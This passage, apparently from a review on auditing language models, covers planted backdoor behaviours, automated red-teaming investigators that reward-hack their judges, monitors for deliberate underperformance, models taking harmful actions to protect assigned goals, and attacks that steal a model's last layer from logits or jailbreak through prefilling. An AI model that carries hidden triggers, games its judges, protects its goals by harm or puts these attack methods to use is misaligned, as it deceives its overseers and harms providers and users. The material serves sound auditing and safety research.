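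Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. It took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to that game, but says both percentages may still be unrepresentative.

Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many possibly worrying transcripts to find them. The task and models were different, so this result can't be compared with the 42% to show that conversation works better than interpretability. But it does show that an agent can find a fair number of planted behaviours by talking to a model, if someone has time to read the transcripts.

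### The same search with a different signal

A cleaner test of access keeps the search fixed and changes only the information that guides it. Jao and Lampinen (2026) came close to this in *Value Probes*. They audited Google's Gemma 3 models for 18 behaviours, including sycophancy and blackmail, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user.

The search keeps four conversations going at once. At each turn, the auditor proposes two next messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the search keeps the four most promising branches. After 12 turns, it has collected 96 answers. The final result is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that a judge gives to any point in the audit.

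The three versions of the search differ in how they decide which branches are promising. The first chooses at random. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 reads each branch and forecasts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the next few turns. The third uses a "value probe", which makes a similar forecast from the target's activations.

To train the probe, Jao and Lampinen took conversations from earlier audits, in which a judge had scored every turn. They wanted a branch to get credit for leading towards a behaviour before the behaviour appears, so they gave each point $s$ in a conversation the value

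$$V(s) = r(s) + 0.9\,\max_{s'} V(s')$$

where $r(s)$ is the judge's score at that point and $s'$ runs over the continuations that the earlier audit had tried. If the judge gave three successive turns 0, 0.1 and 0.9 (invented numbers), the last has a value of 0.9, the second 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, and the first 0.82, although nothing bad had happened yet. The probe is a weighted sum of activations from one layer, fitted to predict these values. A second kind of probe uses the average over continuations instead of the maximum.

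The table gives the mean result over the 18 behaviours. The scores for Petri and for random choice on the smallest model are calculated from the differences given in the paper.

| Search | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, with the same number of tokens | about 0.51 | about 0.57 | about 0.57 |
| Branches chosen at random | about 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Branches ranked by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
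| Branches ranked by the probe (maximum) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Branches ranked by the probe (average) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Replacing Petri's search with several parallel branches raised the score by 0.15 to 0.24, even when branches were chosen at random. This required no additional access. Ranking the branches with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, but Opus 4.8 did about as well from the text alone. When Jao and Lampinen compared the probes with Opus behaviour by behaviour, the average difference was never more than 0.05. In four of the six comparisons, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Of the other two, one favoured the probe and one favoured Opus.

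Activations could replace a strong judge here, but they didn't reveal much that the judge couldn't infer from the conversation. Their main advantage was that the target computes them anyway as it writes its replies, while the Opus version needs 288 extra calls to the judge per audit.

That saving doesn't include training a probe for each behaviour, which requires audits that a judge has already scored. This training is also a second difference between the two versions, since Opus had only instructions. Training a text-based model on the same scored audits would show how much of the probe's performance came from the activations and how much from the training.

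The training examples can come from a model other than the target. Probes trained on conversations with the 4B model worked as well on the two larger models as probes trained on those models' own conversations. They also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, scoring 0.79 against 0.68 for random choice. This helps when the target is well behaved and produces few examples of bad behaviour to learn from. But the auditor still has to run the conversations through the target and record its activations, so she can't use a probe on a model she reaches only through an API.

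### Training a model to report on itself

An auditor with access to the target's weights can also train it to describe its own behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* with eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a planted behaviour. One version switches to French when a rare marker appears in the prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the marker would almost never see the switch in ordinary samples.

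One method compares the target's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts, and takes the average difference as a rough representation of what the model learned. It then trains a small set of extra weights to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another term in the training loss stops the model from acting out the behaviour, such as replying in French, when it should be describing it in English. With the extra weights in place, the auditor questions the model in plain text.

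The method detected all seven behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared it with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one set of extra weights on many models with known behaviours and then attaches them to a new model. The earlier method reported some behaviours every time and others never. When it failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of such false reports.

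Both methods need the target's weights. The new method also needs the target's fine-tuning data and a separate training run for each model. Because the two differ in method and training as well as access, comparing them can't show how much the data alone contributed.

An auditor could also take the simpler approach of reading the data. About 30% of the examples for the French-switching model pair the marker with a French reply, so the auditor would probably notice the pattern within minutes. Kutsyk and Zieliński answer that the reports go beyond the data. Some of their models became harmful much more broadly than their training examples suggested, and the reports described this change. For such models, a fair baseline would be an investigator that has read the same dataset and can also chat with the target.

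Split Personality Training adds a second, honest persona to a model and has it review the model's answers. On Anthropic's auditing game, it reached 96% detection with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 42% for Anthropic's combined agents. But its reviews end in a pass or fail verdict, while the agents had to identify the hidden objective, and an auditor can detect a problem well before being able to identify it.

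## How far can each kind of score be trusted?

Scoring a string on a given model returns the same log-probability every time, apart from small rounding differences. The score has no sampling error and doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation. But it applies only to that string, while an auditor usually wants to know about a behaviour.

### What the probability of a string leaves out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target claims red angers bulls in one answer out of five, using a thousand equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.02%, so an auditor who scores only one of them underestimates the behaviour by a factor of a thousand. The score can also rise when the behaviour doesn't become more frequent. If a new prompt makes the target use the auditor's wording whenever it makes this false claim, that wording's probability rises from 0.02% to 20%, although the target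 makes the claim exactly as often as before.

An auditor can avoid the problem of wording by making the target answer with a single token. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They gave it goals that it could preserve only by doing harm. In the simplest version, the prompt states both options and the model answers A or B. The score is

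$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_r - z_c)}}$$

where $z_r$ is the logit of the letter for the harmful option and $z_c$ that of the letter for refusal. This takes no samples and no judge, but it ignores everything except the two letters. If the model gave the harmful letter 2%, the refusal letter 1% and other text the remaining 97% (invented numbers), the score would still be 67%.

In freer settings the model can choose neither option, for example by finding a safe alternative. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate of harmful actions into two factors: the probability that the model chooses one of the two options, and the probability that, when it does, it chooses the harmful one. When the model had to act over several steps, such as working through a simulated mailbox, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which it never chose either option. An auditor could easily mistake such a low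 rate for refusal.

Still, when the model chose a letter and then acted, its choice almost perfectly predicted its tool call. A fictional setting made the model refuse more often but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from most to least risky. With this model, at least, an auditor could use the score that takes less compute to decide which situations to test, then draw samples to find out how often the harm occurs.

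For harmful requests, Li and colleagues used the opening words of a compliant answer as the string to score. This has a different weakness, because a target can write those words and then continue with something harmless. The reward included a Llama-3.1 8B judge to check for this. Even so, with their smallest investigator, the opening had an average log-probability of −0.0019, or a probability of 99.8%, while the GPT-4 judge accepted the answers to only 84% of the requests. With the larger investigator, the average was −0.00067 and the judge accepted the answers to all of them. Both investigators made the opening nearly certain, so the 16-point difference must come from what the target wrote afterwards.

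Repetition is a third kind of problem, in which the target produces the whole string only because the prompt contains it. To check for this, an auditor could put a harmless sentence in the same prompt. If the target repeats that sentence just as readily, the repetition is mostly evidence that the target follows instructions to copy. The auditor could also discard prompts that share a long run of words with the string, but this filter would miss prompts that paraphrase it.

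Rubrics don't remove this problem, since a judge that reads only the answer can't take the prompt into account. One of Li and colleagues' rubrics concerns the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator's prompt was a first-person account by someone who had been bitten and was changing. Llama continued the account, adding an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that rewrites DNA. The answer does support the claim, and Li and colleagues present it as a hallucination, but most people who saw the prompt would call it fiction.

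### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A judge can accept any wording that fits the rubric, so its verdict is closer than a log-probability score to what the auditor wants to know. The judge also makes mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare.

Suppose the target shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its answers. The judge catches every case, but also flags 1% of the answers that don't show it. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags all 100 real cases and 999 others, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are real. In general, with a true rate $r$, a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are real is

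$$\frac{h\,r}{h\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Actual detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested monitors that read records of AI agents at work and look for behaviour such as deliberate underperformance. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the real cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the behaviour occurred in 0.1% of records, fewer than 2% of the records they flagged would contain it. METR notes that many of its examples came from agents prompted to misbehave and were often obvious, so subtler cases might be harder to catch.

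False alarms also inflate the estimated rate. In the example with 100,000 answers, the judge flags 1.1% of them, eleven times the true rate. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

$$r = \frac{m - f}{h - f}$$

where $m$ is the share of answers flagged. But she has to know $f$ very precisely. If she had tested the judge on 300 harmless answers and seen three false alarms, the 95% range for $f$ would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The true rate could then be anything from zero to 0.9%.

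A judge's false alarms matter more when the auditor allows many tries. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a target that never shows the behaviour would still be scored as succeeding on 22% of rubrics if the auditor counts the best of 25 answers, and on 95% if she counts the best of 300. Success rates that allow hundreds of queries per goal can therefore be trusted only if the judge has very few false alarms or a person reads the successful answers.

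### How well judges agree with people

Five evaluations from 2026 compared judges' labels with human ones: *IndicSafeEval* (2026), *Chain of Risk* (2026), *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *IndicSafe* (2026) and *MHSafeEval* (2026). They all report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

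| Evaluation | What the judge labelled | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafeEval* | Safe or unsafe answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | 0.81–0.84 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Final answers of reasoning models | 0.74 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether an answer violated a given rubric | 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe* | Answers in South Asian languages, by category | 0.56–0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Harm in a counsellor's replies | 0.33–0.39 |

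Kappa between people was 0.76 in *EUDAIMONIA* and 0.68 in *Chain of Risk*, about the same as between the judge and people. In *IndicSafe*, agreement was highest on harmful instructions and lowest on prompts designed to be ambiguous.

The counselling judge agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but its kappa is much less impressive because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. For example, if people call 90% of replies harmful and a judge calls 90% harmful at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Agreement of 87% would then be only 5 points better than chance, which gives a kappa of 0.28.

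*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports plain agreement instead of kappa, arguing that kappa is less informative when one label dominates. Its judge matched the consensus of three experts on 90 of 100 answers, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because a consensus is less affected by individual experts' mistakes. The sample of 100 answers is also far too small to measure the errors that matter for rare behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

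Published error rates can also understate how often a judge is wrong. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge against experts on 270 answers and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which is ten false alarms divided by all 270 answers. Going by the paper's other figures, only about 75 of the answers were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of those. It also missed about 13% of the harmful answers, but the paper reports this as 9.6%.

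The same judge had a precision of 94.4%, meaning that 94.4% of its flags were correct, but about 72% of the answers in the sample were harmful. If a behaviour occurred in only 0.1% of answers and the judge's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Judges also don't agree especially well with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety classifiers, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and found kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. The classifiers still showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers, so an auditor who only wants to rank several models might get the same ranking from any of them. Disagreements affect a search more, because it acts on verdicts about single answers.

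All these checks used answers that researchers had already collected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to adversarial prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack. Judges that did well on ordinary data often did less well on these answers. Attacks can produce distorted text unlike any in the judge's validation data, and a judge validated on one model's answers can do worse on another's. The size of the drop depended on the combination of attack and target model, so an auditor can't apply one standard correction.

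### When a search optimises the judge's score

An investigator makes this worse because it looks for whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the score the answer deserves, $B$ is the judge's bias (for example, towards long answers) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Over many samples the noise averages out, but the bias stays. If the investigator can raise $B$ more easily than $r_{\text{true}}$, training will push it that way. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

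Suppose the investigator finds a prompt whose answers are harmless, but which the judge wrongly flags 30% of the time (invented numbers). This prompt earns a far higher average reward than an honest prompt that elicits the behaviour once in a thousand answers, so training makes prompts like it more common. If the behaviour still occurs in 0.1% of answers, only about 0.3% of the flagged answers now show it, compared with 9% when the false-alarm rate was 1%. The auditor may have measured that 1% rate correctly, but on answers that nobody had selected for their effect on the judge.

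Most research on this problem concerns models that write the judged answers themselves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and tracked their answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models added long self-evaluations to their answers to fool the judge. An investigator in an audit can influence the judge only through what the target writes, which makes its job harder. But a prompt can ask the target for almost any kind of text, including text that happens to mislead a judge.

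There is evidence that investigators exploit judges. In their study of prohibited tasks, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt of Transluce found that the HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders were too easy to exploit to serve as a training reward. A grader that is adequate for marking a fixed set of answers may still be a poor reward.

Padmakumar and colleagues had a similar experience in early experiments, when they trained an investigator on a single goal with a fixed garak detector as the reward. This usually led to simpler prompts and more reward hacking than their later method, which used many goals and model-written rubrics and produced no significant examples of reward hacking. Because the number of goals changed along with the scorer, it isn't clear which change helped. They also didn't have people evaluate the answers.

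In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2026) studied false wins. They trained an investigator to get past the safeguards of language models in financial services. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was supposed to decide whether an answer broke the policy under attack, but it sometimes gave credit for the wrong thing. In an illustration of this mistake, the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe, and the target instead reveals someone's email address and phone number, which may well be a serious failure but isn't the one the auditor was looking for.

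Liu and colleagues collected 274 wins where the judge's own explanation suggested such a mix-up. One of them read all 274 and confirmed that none achieved the goal. Because they chose cases that looked suspicious, the number doesn't show how common false wins are. It also doesn't prove that the investigator had learned to exploit the judge, since a judge can make this mistake on its own.

They then gave the 274 cases to Jev, a specialised decision-making model, which rejected 223 of them (81.4%). On the ordinary records, Jev also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited. It did separate the known false wins from the rest, but part of its success must come from its general tendency to reject cases.

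Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of the records before training on Opus's labels and on 92.3% afterwards. The trained Laya therefore mostly imitates Opus, presumably including many of its mistakes. Liu and colleagues don't report how Laya did on the 274 false wins, which would have been the more interesting test.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to score several criteria separately and multiply the results, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, so that an investigator can't make up for a missing criterion with high scores on the others. An answer that scores 0.9 for harm, 0.9 for detail and 0 for relevance averages 0.6, but the product is 0. Multiplying doesn't help if the same judge is wrong about all the criteria, for instance because a confident tone raises every score.

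*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't keep exploiting the same criterion. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Neither method was designed for investigators. Random removal is risky in an audit because, if the criterion that defines the behaviour drops out, the investigator earns a reward for something else.

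A second judge that reads the prompt can catch problems that aren't visible in the answer, such as an instruction to repeat a sentence or an invitation to write fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues supplement their prompt judge with a simple rule that sets the prompt's score to zero when the formatting suggests that the investigator has answered the harmful request itself instead of asking the target to. The investigator often did this in longer conversations.

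Liu and colleagues also check the investigator's output. In one task, the investigator has to hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a detector. If it omits the number or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing and the attempt looks successful, so the reward gives no credit unless the exact value is present. Rules like this are hard to fool, but most behaviours can't be checked by matching a value.

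A second judge could remove most false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, two judges with independent 1% false-alarm rates would both flag only one in 10,000 harmless answers, and 91% of the answers flagged by both would be real. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, that share would drop to 17%. Two judges built on similar models, or using the same badly written rubric, are unlikely to be independent.

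Auditors can also keep a judge out of training and use it only to measure the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their investigator against GPT-4.1's scores and then measured its success with the HarmBench classifier. Transluce found weaknesses in that classifier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' investigator was not trained against it. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's stays flat, reward hacking is a likely explanation.

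It's easy to hold out a judge only partly. Padmakumar and colleagues measured the 85% success rate on their training goals with a large Qwen model that had not judged any answers during training. But the same model had written the rubrics that the training judge applied, so it had helped shape the reward. They had also used its verdicts on separate examples to choose which version of the investigator to keep, so they had selected, to some extent, for its approval. Their lower figures on new goals came from garak's detectors, which they had not used to make that choice.

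Human spot checks are the best protection against gross errors. If an auditor reads 100 flagged answers and only nine are real, she knows that the reported rate is wrong. Finding the cases the judge missed is much harder. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge misses half of the real cases, only about one in 2,000 unflagged answers is a miss. People are also too slow to score every answer during training. They disagree on borderline cases, so important findings need more than one reader, but only one person reviewed Liu and colleagues' 274 cases.

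Unlike these remedies, the log-probabilities of an open-weight judge give the search a smoother score to follow, as in Yuan and colleagues' search. An auditor can read them even if the target is closed. If the judge is closed and returns only text, the auditor could ask for a graded score or repeat the question many times, but a hundred repeats would rarely distinguish a 0.1% chance of "yes" from a 0.01% chance.

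A finer score isn't necessarily more accurate, and it can lead an investigator to the judge's mistakes as easily as to the behaviour. An auditor who uses a small open judge to steer the search should therefore have a stronger judge, and then a person, check the findings.

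## What do the APIs of closed models still allow?

An auditor can pick an open-weight judge and read all of its log-probabilities, but from a closed target she gets only what the provider's API returns. The table covers one leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as documented between October and early December 2026. "Not mentioned" means the company's guide to the model leaves out the feature, which may still exist elsewhere.

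| Feature | Objective it serves | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Rubrics, and exact strings that come up often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Exact strings the model happens to write | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; withdrawn for Gemini 3 |
| String scoring | Exact strings, and propensity bounds for rubrics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
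| Prefilling | Both | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |
| Readable reasoning | Rubrics about how the model got to its answer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; summaries for Claude Opus 5 | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | Both, through altered copies of the target | Not mentioned; ending for older models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; available for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Any customer can therefore pursue a rubric objective on all three models, but an exact string only if it turns up fairly often.

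### What the companies withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so auditors can apparently still get token log-probabilities from these models, but only for answers generated without reasoning. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

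Even models that return log-probabilities may not return all the alternatives an auditor asks for. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four OpenAI models, and all four returned a log-probability for the token they had picked. Only GPT-5.1 also returned several alternatives. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when the developer requested two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A server error looks more like a fault than a policy, but either way the auditor can't get the alternatives, so she should test the interface before designing a study around it.

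OpenAI has also retired GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the model that Hayase and colleagues attacked through log-probabilities. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice* gives its shutdown date as 28 September 2026, so nobody can now repeat their experiment on the original model.

Google withdrew log-probabilities within about a year of offering them. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* then reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started rejecting these requests that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return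 log-probabilities.

J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026. Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for log-probabilities, as a developer points out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

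Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once called prefilling a "powerful technique" and recommended it for fixing an answer's format or keeping Claude in character. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the current models return an error when an answer is prefilled, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. For an auditor, this is a poor substitute because the target can ignore an instruction to begin with certain words, and the instruction changes the prompt she wanted to test. An auditor who runs Petri on Fable 5.2 also cannot use prefilling.

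Auditors can use fine-tuning to produce a version of the target that refuses less often, like the one Burzyński and colleagues start from. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4.1, which was one of the last models its customers could fine-tune and the target in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. Google, by contrast, announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. An auditor could use a tuned copy of that model to generate examples of a behaviour but would still have to test the original, because tuning may have created the behaviour.

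### Why companies restrict these features

Logits can reveal part of the model that produced them. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a large matrix, $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

Each list of logits is a combination of the same $d$ columns of $W$, where $d$, the model's width, is only a few thousand even though the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. If $d$ were 2, adding multiples of the logits from two prompts would generally be enough to produce the logits for any other prompt. Someone who collects complete logits for many prompts can therefore find $d$ by counting how many of the lists are linearly independent. The lists also determine $W$, apart from an unknown $d \times d$ transformation.

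In 2024, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the complete logits of commercial models from the few log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned, as described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They raised the logits of chosen tokens so that the API would return those tokens' log-probabilities. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder.

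Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found much the same thing in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that customers can use logits to identify a model and detect unannounced changes to it, because the matrix differs from model to model and leaves traces in the logits. Hiding logits also prevents customers from making this check.

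The leak is a good reason to limit string scoring, but not to refuse it, because one layer is a small part of a large model and an audit needs far fewer numbers than this attack does. To establish a width of 4,096, an attacker needs the values of more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million numbers. Li and colleagues' web-text experiment used 500,000 scorings, so a provider whose API returned only the total log-probability of each string could allow a study of that size and stay well below what the attack requires.

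Copying a model's behaviour is harder to prevent. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The copy learns more from the same number of queries if the API also returns log-probabilities for 20 candidate tokens, because these show how the model ranked the tokens it didn't pick. Written-out reasoning also helps because it contains the intermediate steps. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its stated reasons for hiding the raw reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to keep monitoring that reasoning.

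Anthropic leaves Claude Opus 5's reasoning text empty by default but returns a readable summary on request. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the API may decline a request that pushes the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, under the category "reasoning_extraction". Reasoning from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. These restrictions make copying harder, but a competitor can still collect ordinary answers, which no provider can hide from its customers.

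Prefilling and log-probabilities also help people who want to misuse a model. Li and colleagues had to search for prompts that made a compliant opening likely, but prefilling lets an attacker write that opening directly. Log-probabilities guide an attacker's search just as well as an auditor's. These are good reasons to withhold the features from anonymous customers, but weaker reasons to withhold them from an auditor under contract. A company can give such an auditor access that its public API lacks.

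### Reasoning and the probability of an answer

Suppose OpenAI or Google returned log-probabilities for the answers of their reasoning models tomorrow. An auditor still couldn't read off the probability of an answer $y$, because it is a sum over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model could write first:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

The API would return $p(y \mid x, r)$ only for the chain the model had just written. To use invented numbers, a model might reach a false conclusion in one chain out of 100 and then state it in a particular wording half the time. After any other chain, that wording has a probability of one in a billion. Its true probability is 0.005, but an auditor who scores it after a single chain will get one in a billion 99% of the time, which is too low by a factor of five million.

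She can draw many chains and average the probabilities. If she averages the log-probabilities instead, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound, but here it is about 1.2 in a billion, too low to be useful. Even if she averages the probabilities, she needs about 300 chains for a 95% chance of including one that leads to the false conclusion.

Without log-probabilities, she would need about 600 ordinary answers to have the same chance of seeing the exact wording. Log-probabilities only halve her work here, because the rare event is in the reasoning, which she still has to sample. If the wording were also rare, say one in a million even after the false conclusion, log-probabilities would save her far more work.

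To do much better, the auditor would have to score the reasoning as well as the answer, using a proposal model that writes chains of reasoning leading to the behaviour, as in the propensity bound. She can do this with an open-weight reasoning model, but with a closed one she can't see the raw chains or submit her own. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help, because the target didn't generate its answer from the summary.

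OpenAI's smaller models let an auditor switch reasoning off, so she doesn't have to sum over possible reasoning traces. But she then measures how likely the string is when the model answers immediately. If the customers she is concerned about use the model with reasoning on, the probability for them may be far higher or lower.

### Scoring a string with prefilling

Prefilling returns no numbers, but an auditor can use it to estimate the probability of a string when the target answers without reasoning. She fixes the first few tokens of the string, lets the target write one more, and repeats this to see how often the next token is the right one. She does this at every position and multiplies the shares. With $n$ samples at each position, the relative error of the product is roughly

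$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{1-p_t}{p_t}}$$

where $p_t$ is the true probability of the token at position $t$.

For the earlier string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, every term in the sum is 1, so 100 samples per position give an error of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 45%. That takes 2,000 one-token samples. If she sampled whole answers and counted exact copies instead, she would need about five million answers for the same precision, because she would have to see about five copies and the string appears about once in a million answers.

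The price of those answers also depends on how much the model reasons. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* gives a standard price of $20 per million output tokens, which include reasoning tokens, from December 2026. If, for illustration, each answer took 500 tokens of reasoning and 20 of text, scoring this one string after one prompt would cost more than $50,000.

An error of 45% is large for a measurement but small enough for comparing prompts. If a second prompt makes the string 38 times more likely, as in the earlier example, 2,000 samples per prompt would almost always be enough to rank the two correctly. Li and colleagues' training uses only this ranking, so prefilling could in principle replace string scoring there, but their 500,000 scorings would take a billion samples at 2,000 each. An auditor could reasonably use this method to check a few dozen strings, but not to train an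 investigator.

A single unlikely token can reduce the estimate for a whole string to zero. If the token has a probability of 0.001, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. An auditor would do better to take a few samples at every position first, then several thousand at the position where the right token didn't appear.

The method fails if the target writes a new hidden chain of reasoning for each sample. Suppose every token of the string is 90% likely under half of the chains and 10% likely under the other half. The string's true probability is about 6%, nearly all of it from the first half. But the auditor would see the right token 50% of the time at each position, and multiplying the 20 rates would again give one in a million. She would have to keep one chain fixed while she worked through all 20 positions, then repeat the process with other chains. She can't do this on Fable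 5.2, because the model always reasons and the API rejects a partly written answer.

### The model and the system around it

Measurements from a model's weights and from its API can differ and both be correct. Suppose a model would write a harmful answer 2% of the time without a filter, and the filter stops nine out of ten of these. Log-probabilities computed from the weights would reflect the 2% rate, while users of the API would receive harmful answers 0.2% of the time. The 0.2% rate is the relevant one for the product as sold, but the 2% rate matters if the filter fails, the company removes it for some customers, or someone steals the weights.

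Anthropic labels the answers its safety classifiers stop, which helps an auditor separate the classifier's behavior from the model's. Suppose she samples 1,000 answers, of which two are harmful and 28 come back as classifier refusals. If the classifier runs only after the model has written its answer, the model's own rate of harmful answers in the sample is between 0.2% and 3%, depending on how many of the 28 were harmful. The classifier can also refuse a request before the model produces any output, in which case she can't tell what the model would have done.

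Developers can have Anthropic automatically pass a declined request to another model. For Fable 5.2, the permitted replacements are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. This is convenient for a product, but in an audit it would mix answers from two models. The auditor should leave the option off, or at least record which model wrote each answer.

Google's routing of retired models can cause the same mix-up even if the auditor changes nothing. Since October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an auditor's script still uses the old name, a change in results halfway through a long study may come from the switch in models rather than from her prompts.

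Sampling settings also affect what an auditor can see. Many systems use a cutoff called top-p, which keeps tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and excludes the rest. In an example from Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a Japanese-language page on generation settings, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system picks only from the first two, so an auditor would never see the third, however many samples they drew, even though the model gives it a probability of 10%.

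This matters for rare behaviour, which often begins with an unlikely token. One of the developers who tested OpenAI's log-probabilities claims that GPT-5 models used a fixed cutoff of 0.98. If so, a token from the least likely 2% could never appear in a sample, and an auditor's finding of no harmful answers would reflect the cutoff as well as the model's behaviour. Auditors can't avoid this on the newest models by choosing their own settings, because Gemini 4 Argon ignores temperature and top-p, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept them. Greedy decoding, which Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues relied on, normally requires control over one of these settings, so studies of these models have to use random samples.

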